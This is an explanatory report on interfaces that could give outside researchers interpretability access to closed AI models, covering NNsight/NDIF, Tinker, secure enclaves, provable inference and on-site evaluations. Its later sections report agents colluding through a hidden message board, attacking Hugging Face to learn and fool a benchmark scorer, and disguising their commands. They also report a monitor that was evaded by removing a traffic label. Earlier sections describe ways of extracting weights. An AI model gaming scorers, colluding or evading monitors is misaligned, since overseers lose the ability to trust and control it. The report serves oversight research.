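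The main public example combines NNsight, a free Python library for writing intervention code, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs the code on large models. NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so researchers cannot use it to study Claude or GPT-6, but it shows how a developer could build this kind of interface for a closed model.

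### One patch, requested in two ways

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a small patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The model completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". When the researcher copies in one activation from a prompt about the Colosseum, taken at the last token of the landmark's name, the answer changes to "Rome".

No provider offers a fixed-function endpoint for this on a closed model, but a request to one might look like this:

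```
{
  "operation": "patch",
  "model": "llama-3.1-8b",
  "layer": 5,
  "from": {"text": "The Colosseum is located in the city of", "position": -7},
  "into": {"text": "The Louvre is located in the city of", "position": -7},
  "measure": {" Rome": 1, " Paris": -1}
}
```

Position −7, counted from the end of the prompt, is the last token of the landmark's name in both prompts. The reply would be a single number, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

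Here is the same experiment as an NNsight program, adapted to the syntax that PyPI's *nnsight* gives for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026:

```
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]
rome, paris = [model.tokenizer.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)[0]
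               for w in (" Rome", " Paris")]
layer = model.model.layers[5]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer.output[1, -7] = layer.output[0, -7]
    logits = model.output.logits[1, -1]
    diff = (logits[rome] - logits[paris]).save()
```

The model processes both prompts together, as rows 0 and 1 of a batch. The first line inside the "with" block overwrites the Louvre's vector with the Colosseum's, and the later layers compute as usual. The setting "remote=True" sends the job to NDIF. Without it, the same program runs on the researcher's own machine.

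The fixed endpoint is better for this experiment because the request is shorter, doesn't depend on a library, and leaves less to get wrong. The program becomes useful when the researcher wants to change the experiment.

### Experiments that need a program

Suppose she suspects that a single direction d, of length 1, carries the landmark's city. She would then want to copy only that part of the vector:

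h_into → h_into + (d · (h_from − h_into)) d

If h_into is (3, 1, 0), h_from is (1, 2, 4) and d is (0, 0, 1), the result is (3, 1, 4). The third number comes from the Colosseum prompt, and the first two are unchanged from h_into. In NNsight, she can do this by rewriting one line, but the endpoint above can copy only whole vectors. If the provider also let her download activations and upload edited ones, she could do the arithmetic herself, but then the activations would leave the provider's machines.

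Other experiments are harder to build from separate requests:

- Midpoint gradients, which make attribution patching more accurate, require her to set an activation to a new value and take a gradient in the same run.
- She may want to steer a long answer only at tokens where a probe gives a high score. The program has to check the probe and apply the change before the model produces the next token.
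- Some methods alter the backward pass. NNsight programs can set the gradient to zero at one layer or double it at another. Building a J++ lens requires this kind of control.
- A program can train a probe, or even an SAE, next to the model and return only the finished result, which avoids downloading terabytes of activations.

A provider could add an endpoint for any of these after hearing that researchers want it. But researchers who invent a method need the endpoint before anyone else has heard of the method, so they would have to wait for the provider to add it or develop the method on another model.

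### How NNsight and NDIF run a program

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, a remote job goes through six steps:

1. NNsight downloads the model's configuration and builds an empty copy, with the name and shape of every part but no weights.
2. The "with" block, called the tracing context, records the researcher's operations without running them. When her program refers to a layer's output, it gets a placeholder. Each operation on the placeholder adds a step to the record.
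3. When the block ends, NNsight turns the record into an intervention graph, a description of what to compute and where to connect it to the model. Optionally, it first tests the steps on fake data of the right shape, which catches many mistakes before the job leaves her machine.
4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a JSON text file. NDIF puts it in a queue for the right model.
5. The server runs the model and inserts the researcher's steps where the graph specifies. If several GPUs each hold a slice of a vector, the server first assembles the whole vector, then divides it up again afterwards.
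6. The server deletes each intermediate value once no later step needs it, except those the program marked with ".save()". The researcher's computer downloads the saved values.

In the patching example, the program saves only the logit difference, so she receives a single number. If she had written `layer.output.save()`, she would have received about 8 KB per token.

The intervention graph has a precise definition. The model's own computation is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V contains values, A contains operations and E contains the arrows between them. The researcher's edit is a second graph, C' = (V', A', E'). Two sets of links join them:

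getters: G ⊆ V × A'

setters: S ⊆ V' × A

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter passes the result back to one of the model's operations. In the example, a getter passes layer 5's output to the copying step, and a setter passes the edited output to the next layer.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. A program therefore can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5. Doing so would take two passes. NNsight can bundle several passes into a "session", which is sent as one request and keeps values from earlier passes on the server for later ones.

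NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded for all its users. In the published version, jobs run on it one at a time, and the server removes the steps each user added when their job ends. The designers also planned to run several users' prompts in a single forward pass, with each user's program restricted to its own rows of the batch.

### Speed, and the gap NDIF tries to close

The advantage of sharing shows up mostly in loading time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences like the John and Mary example, on their own GPU machine and through NDIF:

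| | Own machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: getting the model ready | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B: patching | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B: getting the model ready | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B: patching | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

With the larger model, NDIF saves 43 seconds of loading but adds about 0.4 seconds to each patch. A researcher who already has suitable GPUs would save time by using her own machine for more than about 114 patches, if she would otherwise send each one to NDIF as a separate request. For a long series of experiments, researchers' lack of GPUs is therefore a better reason to use NDIF than speed. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory for its weights alone.

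Comparing NDIF with Petals, an older system for sharing large models, shows the benefit of sending code to the model. Petals spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. It can return activations from intermediate layers, but users have to edit them on their own machines and send them back. Over a connection of about 60 MB per second, Petals and NDIF took similar times for ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster for patching because it sent back only the final measurement. In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, one layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each take up 1.6 GB. Sending them to the user and back at that speed would take almost a minute.

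NDIF's designers wanted to help researchers study larger models. They surveyed research papers and found that most used weak models. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The papers came from the reference list of a single review, so the exact ratios may not hold for the whole field. The ratios also exclude work done only on closed models. NDIF can't help with the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones.

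### Current versions send source code

The JSON graph had a security advantage because it was a list of operations, and a server could in principle check each one against a list of those it allowed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted this with Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon let them attach any code to a model on a remote cluster. Sharing a running model was therefore unsafe, so each researcher needed a separate copy.

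NNsight has since moved closer to Garçon, and by January 2026 it was sending the researcher's functions themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman's pull request (a proposed set of changes to the library) for version 0.5.16 replaced compiled Python bytecode with source code, partly so that a researcher with Python 3.10 could use a server with Python 3.11. The new code packs the functions with cloudpickle, a tool for sending Python objects between computers. Researchers can also send their own modules if the server doesn't have them.

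The documentation for NNsight 0.8.4 tells people to write ordinary Python inside the tracing block, including loops and lists, which makes the library easier to use. But a server that runs ordinary Python is harder to secure than one that reads a list of tensor operations, because Python code can try to open files, contact other computers or inspect the program around it. The pickle format is itself a risk, because a malicious file can run code as the server unpacks it. Safety depends on how well the server confines the program, for example in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to files.

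Someone who broke out of such a sandbox on NDIF could disrupt other people's jobs or read their data, but the public can already download most of the weights there. On a closed developer's machines, they might find the weights of a frontier model, so the developer might prefer the older graph format even though it is less convenient.

The January version also lets the server pause a job while the researcher's own computer runs part of the program and sends back the results. This is useful for code that needs her local files. If a closed developer offered this feature, it would be a second way for internal values to leave the developer's servers, so any limit on saved values would have to cover it too.

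### What a closed developer would have to change

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They say companies could technically support the system while protecting their weights, and they encourage commercial providers to consider adopting it. The server software, in NDIF's repository *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023), has an MIT licence, so a developer could run and modify its own copy without asking permission. No developer of a leading closed model appears to have done so.

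The software would need substantial changes first, because its designers could assume that users already had the weights.

#### Restricting what programs can do

NNsight gives programs access to a model's parameters. NDIF provides a copy of them, so one user can't damage the model for everyone else. That is enough for Llama, whose parameters are public, but the developer of a closed model would have to prevent programs from reading the parameters.

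It would also have to block indirect ways of reading the weights. Version 0.8.4's logit lens example takes an activation from one layer and passes it through the model's final matrix, W_U. A program could instead pass in vectors the researcher chose and use the algebra described earlier to recover the whole matrix. The same method works on any other part that multiplies its input by a matrix. A developer could instead offer the logit lens as a built-in function that returns only the top few words, and let programs read and change activations only in the residual stream, at a few widely spaced layers.

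#### Keeping users apart

Running jobs one at a time is the simplest way to separate users. Running them together uses the GPUs more efficiently but brings back the risk of mixing up users' activations. A developer would also have to stop programs that run for too long.

#### Limiting what leaves the server

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024), one of NDIF's designers, proposed limiting how much data users can download, so that copying a very large model would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years. Bau argues that researchers could work within a tight limit because they can do most of their analysis on the server.

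A daily download limit could make copying a model slow while still allowing some useful research. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes each. If a service limits each of its 200 users to 50 MB a day, together they could download 10 GB a day and would need 200 days to copy the model. For one user, 50 MB is enough for 8,000 patching results, or for the 1,000 activations in the earlier example of a probe for lies, but SAE training would have to run on the server.

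A download limit protects the bulk of the weights much better than it protects smaller secrets, such as the number of layers, which fits in a single byte. A thief could also store each weight less precisely and finish in a quarter of the time. So a download limit must be combined with restrictions on what programs can read.

#### Hiding the architecture

With NNsight, the researcher's computer first downloads a description of every part of the model. Printing this description shows how many layers the model has, what they contain and how they connect. NNsight can also trace the code inside a part, and its error messages include the code that failed. These features are useful for debugging, but they would reveal a closed model's design.

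A developer could replace the real names with labels such as "point A" and "point B", and tell researchers only that these points are roughly a third and two thirds of the way through the model. It would also have to shorten error messages. Researchers would find it harder to test programs before sending them, unless the developer supplied a small mock model with the same labels.

The length of the residual stream vector is harder to hide. The developer could add extra numbers to each vector and scramble the result, but someone with enough vectors could still count the independent directions, as with logits. Accepting that leak might be simpler. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that architecture may not be the most important secret, because changes to it account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer.

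Bau also suggests that a neutral organisation could host closed models, which would reassure researchers who don't want the developer to see their work. But the developer would have to trust that organisation to keep the weights secure, which is a lot to ask when the developer can run the same software itself.

### Tinker: a few operations that users can combine

A provider can also offer a small set of basic operations for users to combine, without running any of the users' code. Thinking Machines does this for training with Tinker, a fine-tuning service it launched in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

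Earlier fine-tuning services, such as OpenAI's, were closer to fixed-function endpoints. As Redwood Research explains, customers submitted examples, and the provider trained the model with its own algorithm. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a different division of labour. The user writes a training loop that runs on her own computer, which needs no GPU, and calls four main functions:

- "sample" generates text from the current model.
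- "forward_backward" runs training examples through the model and accumulates gradients.
- "optim_step" uses those gradients to update the model.
- "save_state" stores the result.

In reinforcement learning, for example, the user's program samples some answers, scores them on the user's computer, sends them back with their scores through "forward_backward", calls "optim_step" and repeats. The user can change what the scores reward without changing anything on the server. Thinking Machines' *Loss functions* lists four built-in loss functions, one for learning from examples and three for reinforcement learning, and users can also write their own.

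The two-step exchange described earlier lets a user keep her own loss function on her computer. It requires one more forward pass, so Thinking Machines estimates that it takes 1.5 times the usual computation.

Tinker trains only LoRAs, small sets of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA adds two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total. Many users can therefore share one copy of the large model, and the server can process their requests together. Thinking Machines says LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes.

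Like NDIF, Tinker offers open-weight models, which range from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that they now include Inkling, which Thinking Machines trained itself. Users can download their finished LoRAs, but a closed developer would probably keep LoRAs on the server because their shapes would reveal the sizes of the model's matrices.

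Thinking Machines' Tinker is also not an interpretability service. Its *TrainingClient* functions return log-probabilities and training results, and none of them reads or changes activations. Redwood Research, which had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports, thinks most machine-learning research at AI companies could use an interface like this. It names interpretability as the main exception for frontier models.

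#### The same idea for activations

Nothing prevents a provider from applying Tinker's approach to activations. A patch halfway between two prompts might look like this, in an invented notation:

```
a = run("The Colosseum is located in the city of")
b = run("The Louvre is located in the city of")
h = mix(read(a, "point A", -7), read(b, "point A", -7), 0.5)
c = run("The Louvre is located in the city of", write=h, at=("point A", -7))
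logit_difference(c, " Rome", " Paris")
```

Each letter on the left stands for something the server keeps, and only the last line returns a number. With a few more operations, such as a dot product and a gradient, the same notation would cover probes, steering, ablation and midpoint gradients. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* thought that storing and adding residual streams, even at one layer, would allow most interpretability work on frontier models.

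One difficulty is that operations can be safe separately but not together. For example, a researcher who can both write a matrix's input and read its output can work out the matrix. The provider would therefore have to consider each new operation in combination with the existing ones.

The second is delay. If a researcher wants to change an activation in a way that the operations don't cover, her computer has to calculate the change while the model is paused. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, making one such change per token would add 50 seconds to a 500-token answer, and the GPUs might be idle during that time. NNsight avoids this by running the calculation next to the model. Another commenter in the same discussion had heard from NNsight's engineers that the simple operations in its graphs carried little risk, but still thought that accepting any outside code gave attackers many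 more opportunities than accepting none.

### How the designs compare

| | Fixed-function endpoint | Combinable operations | Intervention code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Wait for the provider | Possible if the operations cover them | Usually possible at once |
| Work for the provider | Small at first, more with each new method | Moderate, plus checks on combinations | Large at first, mostly for security |
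| Analysis on the server | Only what the provider built in | Simple calculations | Anything, including training |
| What the provider can check | The whole request | Each operation and its order | The program, with more effort |
| Public example | Ember | Tinker, for training only | NNsight with NDIF |

A fixed endpoint can be less efficient than it looks, because researchers with unusual needs end up sending many small requests. A map of 8,000 patches, sent one at a time with the 0.4-second overhead measured on Llama 3.1 70B, would need about 50 minutes for communication alone. A program could run all 8,000 in a single job. The provider of a fixed endpoint could fix this by accepting batches, which is a small step towards combinable operations.

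A program helps reproducibility by recording the entire experiment. Researchers could store the original intervention graphs as text files and compare versions. Fixed requests are easier to repeat, but readers have to trust the provider's description of what "patch" does, including where in the layer it makes the change. Programs can also become outdated as the software changes. The paper's patching example had to unpack a layer's output before editing it, whereas version 0.8.4's example for GPT-2 edits the output directly. NNsight now has a function that compares the researcher's software with the server's and reports differences in important packages.

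The designs differ most in how well the provider can inspect requests. A fixed request can do only what its form allows, so the provider can check it automatically. The provider can read submitted code, but a few lines of arithmetic could encode part of a weight matrix in what looks like an ordinary measurement. Reading code is therefore a poor substitute for restricting what it can access, and a cautious provider might also review outputs before releasing them.

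An auditor who submits a program shows the developer exactly what she is testing, and the developer could later train the model to pass. Tinker reveals less because the scoring and the loss stay on the user's computer. An interface for activations could keep her test private in the same way only by sending her the activations, which would expose more of the model.

The developer's own security may be the best reason to build the middle design, an interface with a few well-chosen operations. Redwood Research guesses that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies run their scripts on machines with access to the weights, which an employee or a misaligned AI agent could then copy. The interface would reduce that risk. Once staff depended on it, opening a restricted version to outsiders would take much less work than building one only for them.

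## Approved analyses and proof of which model was run

A developer that accepts outside code can also insist on approving each program and agreeing beforehand on what its output may contain. The researcher gets back a few numbers, while the model and its activations stay with the developer. This might suit a developer that would refuse to open a standing interface, but the researcher has to trust that the numbers came from the model the developer actually sells.

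### From mock model to released result

PySyft, an open-source library from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages this kind of arrangement. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how a job proceeds:

1. Each organisation puts its secret asset, such as a model or a test set, on its own server. It also provides a mock version with the same format but made-up contents.
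2. The researcher writes her analysis in Python and tests it on the mocks. She submits the code with policies that state which inputs it may use, how it may run and what may leave.
3. Each organisation reviews the code and the policies, then approves or refuses the job.
4. The software runs the approved code on the real assets and sends the result only to the people the policies name.

PySyft's reviewers could have a lot to check, because researchers could write any code and import any package. NDIF, by contrast, runs its users' programs without a person approving each one.

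*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reported a plan for civil society researchers to use PySyft to audit recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft. The two companies had joined a project with the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. Recommenders suit this method because an auditor can answer many questions about them with totals and averages, without seeing any one user's records. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later listed both companies among OpenMined's pilots and partnerships, but gave no findings from the audits.

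### Secure enclaves

During a run, some computer has to hold both the model and the researcher's data, and whoever controls that computer can normally read both. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, prevents this. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's administrator can't read it.

Each side also needs to know what software is running in the enclave before it sends anything. The hardware provides this information through attestation. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application, and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. Changing one line of the application would change its hash. A checking service verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If they match, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the researcher sends her encrypted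 data.

A developer could also demand attestation from the researcher's computer before sending her any activations. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical standard, lists hidden states and activations among the values that a provider may release under stricter rules than ordinary output.

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave on a GPU at under 5%. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker and the checking service, and attackers have broken earlier secure hardware by inducing faults in it or measuring side effects such as timing. These attacks are a greater concern if the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has physical access to the chip that is supposed to protect the researcher's secrets.

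### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

In 2024, OpenMined tested the whole procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The job ran the model on those rows in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU and sent the results to the researcher, but it didn't examine any activations.

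Creating and approving the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and fits easily on one GPU, while a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues warn that a cluster of enclaves could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between GPUs. In their pilot, the researcher also saw GPT-2's full architecture. They suggest adding NNsight so that researchers could propose a computation without learning a closed model's design.

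Google DeepMind went further in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined calls the model "frontier class", an overstatement for a small, low-cost model from 2025. But the weights and the prompts were both really secret, which was not the case in 2024.

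Both pilots dealt with prompts and answers. An enclave could also run a program that reads activations, since attestation works for any software, but no developer seems to have allowed this on a closed model.

### Training a probe inside the boundary

The earlier example of a lie-detection probe shows what an approved interpretability job might look like. The researcher has 1,000 labelled statements and wants to study layer 40. Her submission could specify:

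- Inputs: an exact version of the model, and her statements, which the developer can't read.
- Computation: record the activation at the last token of each statement. Use 800 statements to compute the direction w, the difference between the average activations for lies and for true statements, and choose a threshold. Test the probe on the other 200.
- Outputs: w, the threshold and the number of correct answers in the test.
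- Running conditions: one run of at most ten minutes, after which the enclave deletes everything else.

Suppose the probe gets 182 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 91% with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If each activation has 8,192 numbers, w is 16 KB, compared with 16 MB for the activations she would otherwise have downloaded. She could then use w with a hosted probe, if the developer offers one.

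Even this small output can reveal individual activations if she runs the job repeatedly. Say the training set contains two lies, with an average activation of (2, 1, 0), and the average for true statements is (1, 1, 1). The job returns w = (1, 0, −1). She adds a third lie, runs the job again and gets (1, 1, −1), so the average for lies has moved by (0, 1, 0). Because that average now covers three statements, the new activation must differ from the old average by three times as much, or (0, 3, 0).

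The developer could refuse small groups and near-identical repeats, or add random noise to w. Bluemke and colleagues point to differential privacy, a mathematical method that strictly limits how much a result can reveal about any one data point. As with hosted probes, these protections may not be worth the trouble at a single middle layer.

### The cost to exploratory work

The researcher knows that the probe failed on 18 statements, but she didn't ask which ones. She submits a second job and finds that most of them are about dates. Testing whether an earlier layer handles dates better takes a third job. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in the pilot, 20 rounds would take more than nine hours of everybody's time. Reviewing a complicated program could take much longer than reviewing one that runs GPT-2 on five rows. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also required all the parties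 to be online at once.

So the design slows any work in which one result determines the next question, such as following a surprising patch from layer to layer. She can avoid some of the delay by planning ahead. For example, one job could train probes at all 80 layers and return each probe's accuracy, along with the number of each failed statement.

Planning doesn't help her find things she wouldn't think to ask about, such as whether a "coffee" feature is also active on "coffins". Mock assets don't help either, because their contents are invented. She could explore an open-weight model first and use the approved jobs to test what she finds, but this works only for things the two models have in common.

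The enclave hides the researcher's statements from the developer but not her method, since both sides had to read and sign all the code in the 2024 pilot. A developer that disliked her question could refuse the job.

### Checking which model ran

A researcher who receives an accuracy of 91% has no direct way to tell which model produced it. The developer might have used an older version, a compressed copy or one with extra safety training, perhaps by accident. Bluemke and colleagues call this "the edit problem", where the recipient of information can't tell whether its holder altered it before sharing it.

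Attestation can help if it covers the weights as well as the software. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, does this with a Merkle tree. The software splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes together until only one, the root, is left. For four blocks:

root = H( H(H(b₁), H(b₂)), H(H(b₃), H(b₄)) )

Changing any weight in b₃ changes the hash of b₃, the hash above it and the root. Anyone can recompute the root of an open-weight model. The researcher can't do this for a closed model, but she could check that her enclave and the commercial service attest to the same root. For this check, the developer would have to run at least part of its commercial service in enclaves too. If that service stored its weights at lower precision, the roots would differ even though the developer considered both versions the same model.

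This kind of attestation would cover activations as well as text, because the hardware vouches for the entire program that produced them.

A trusted party with a copy of the weights could instead repeat the computation and compare results. Exact matches are hard to get because GPUs round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. DiFR therefore measures how far the tokens diverge from a trusted run rather than requiring them to be identical.

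Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, objects that approximate matching lets a dishonest provider hide things in the differences. He argues that common serving software produces the same results when run under the same conditions, so a checker who reproduced those conditions could demand an exact match. Both exact and approximate matching would require much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but an outside party would need access to the weights, perhaps in an enclave.

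### Provable inference

Provable inference removes the need to trust a chip or show anyone the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the provider to one set of weights. It then attaches a mathematical proof to a reply, showing that those weights produced the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype, FlashProve, in November.

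Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two matrices A and B gives C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Fully multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the test takes about 50 million. A wrong C will almost certainly fail the test if the provider couldn't predict r. FlashProve uses a more elaborate system, a zkSNARK, which also hides the weights from the checker.

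Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
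| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds, without a GPU |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times as much |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number.

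Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for a commercial service, but spot checks might not be. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, so an evaluator could collect replies and have a random sample proved. If the provider had substituted another model for 1% of the replies, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one substituted reply. At full length, those proofs would take about 47 minutes on one H100.

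FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out agents' transcripts. In August, a startup called Attestable announced a proof system with a 16,000-token limit but labelled its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Anthropic also doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its machine-checked security proofs and the code that runs all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

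FlashProve proves which weights produced a reply's tokens. Its main limitation for interpretability is that it doesn't prove that an activation or a probe's accuracy, sent separately, came from the same computation. A future version could in principle cover a chosen activation, but would need further additions to cover probe training or activation patching.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its production systems come from a particular set of weights. In an October update to its safety roadmap, the company reported that it now signs all internal token traffic, and that this had caught one rare, harmless glitch. These checks are for the company's own security, and outsiders can't use them.

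Even a perfect proof of the weights wouldn't cover everything a developer puts around a model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable. The card described a classifier that looked for people using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibited, and silently degraded the model's behaviour when it found them. An interpretability researcher might set off such a classifier. If the developer responded by switching to a weaker model, a proof tied to the weights would expose the switch. If it steered the same model instead, she could detect this only if the proof or attestation also covered the steering code.

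## Outside researchers working on the developer's premises

The commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described in the first section, are documented as providing text and sometimes log-probabilities, but no activations, features or steering controls. A developer could still give selected researchers more access under a private agreement. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier models had tested checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an API. Some of these checkpoints were unreleased, and some lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

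In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and argue that it is safer for the developer than remote access. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls. They think this danger may be especially serious for interfaces that expose logits, activations or weights. On its own premises, a developer can supply the computers, supervise the visitors and check what they take away. Large amounts of data are also less of a problem, because the 8 TB of activations needed to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would not have to leave the building.

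However, the developers didn't set up these programmes mainly for interpretability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Activations could help directly with only the last of these problems.

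### METR's first visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. These systems covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR thought this would have been hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Even an API that returned all of the model's activations would not have revealed the flaw.

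METR next visited OpenAI, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another created a message board in the cache of a shared software store. About 1,200 of them used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

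Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about the data and to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They had two main sources:

- the contents of the message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their raw chains of thought, which OpenAI hides from ordinary customers

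Both sources are text and include no activations. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues, so they couldn't have recorded its activations themselves.

OpenAI could have produced activations afterwards. Running a model once over a saved transcript recomputes them, as long as the transcript contains every token the model processed. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each (OpenAI redacted the real figures), they would total 1.3 billion tokens. Processing them would take about 2.6 hours at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking on ten machines, or longer if the model slows down on very long texts.

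A probe for reward hacking could then have pointed the investigators to passages worth reading. Instead, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. A probe would still have detected only what it was trained to detect, and according to Charnock and colleagues, the record was missing around 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. Those agents had also learned to disguise some of their commands, which METR found in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

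A commenter on the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity and that they analysed the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the misbehaviour. The second problem is serious, because a model colluding with the agents could have left things out of its analysis. Activations would give investigators a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on another model's honesty.

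METR has since called for more access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what it wants:

- to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts or environments
- interviews with staff
- to search the training data for similar incidents

None of these is a request for activations, but investigators who could run the model on OpenAI's machines would need only a little extra software to record the activations.

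OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR print only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, while the private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis was 91 pages long and that OpenAI's own, published the same day, was 37.

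### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators with ongoing access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

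The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require redactions.

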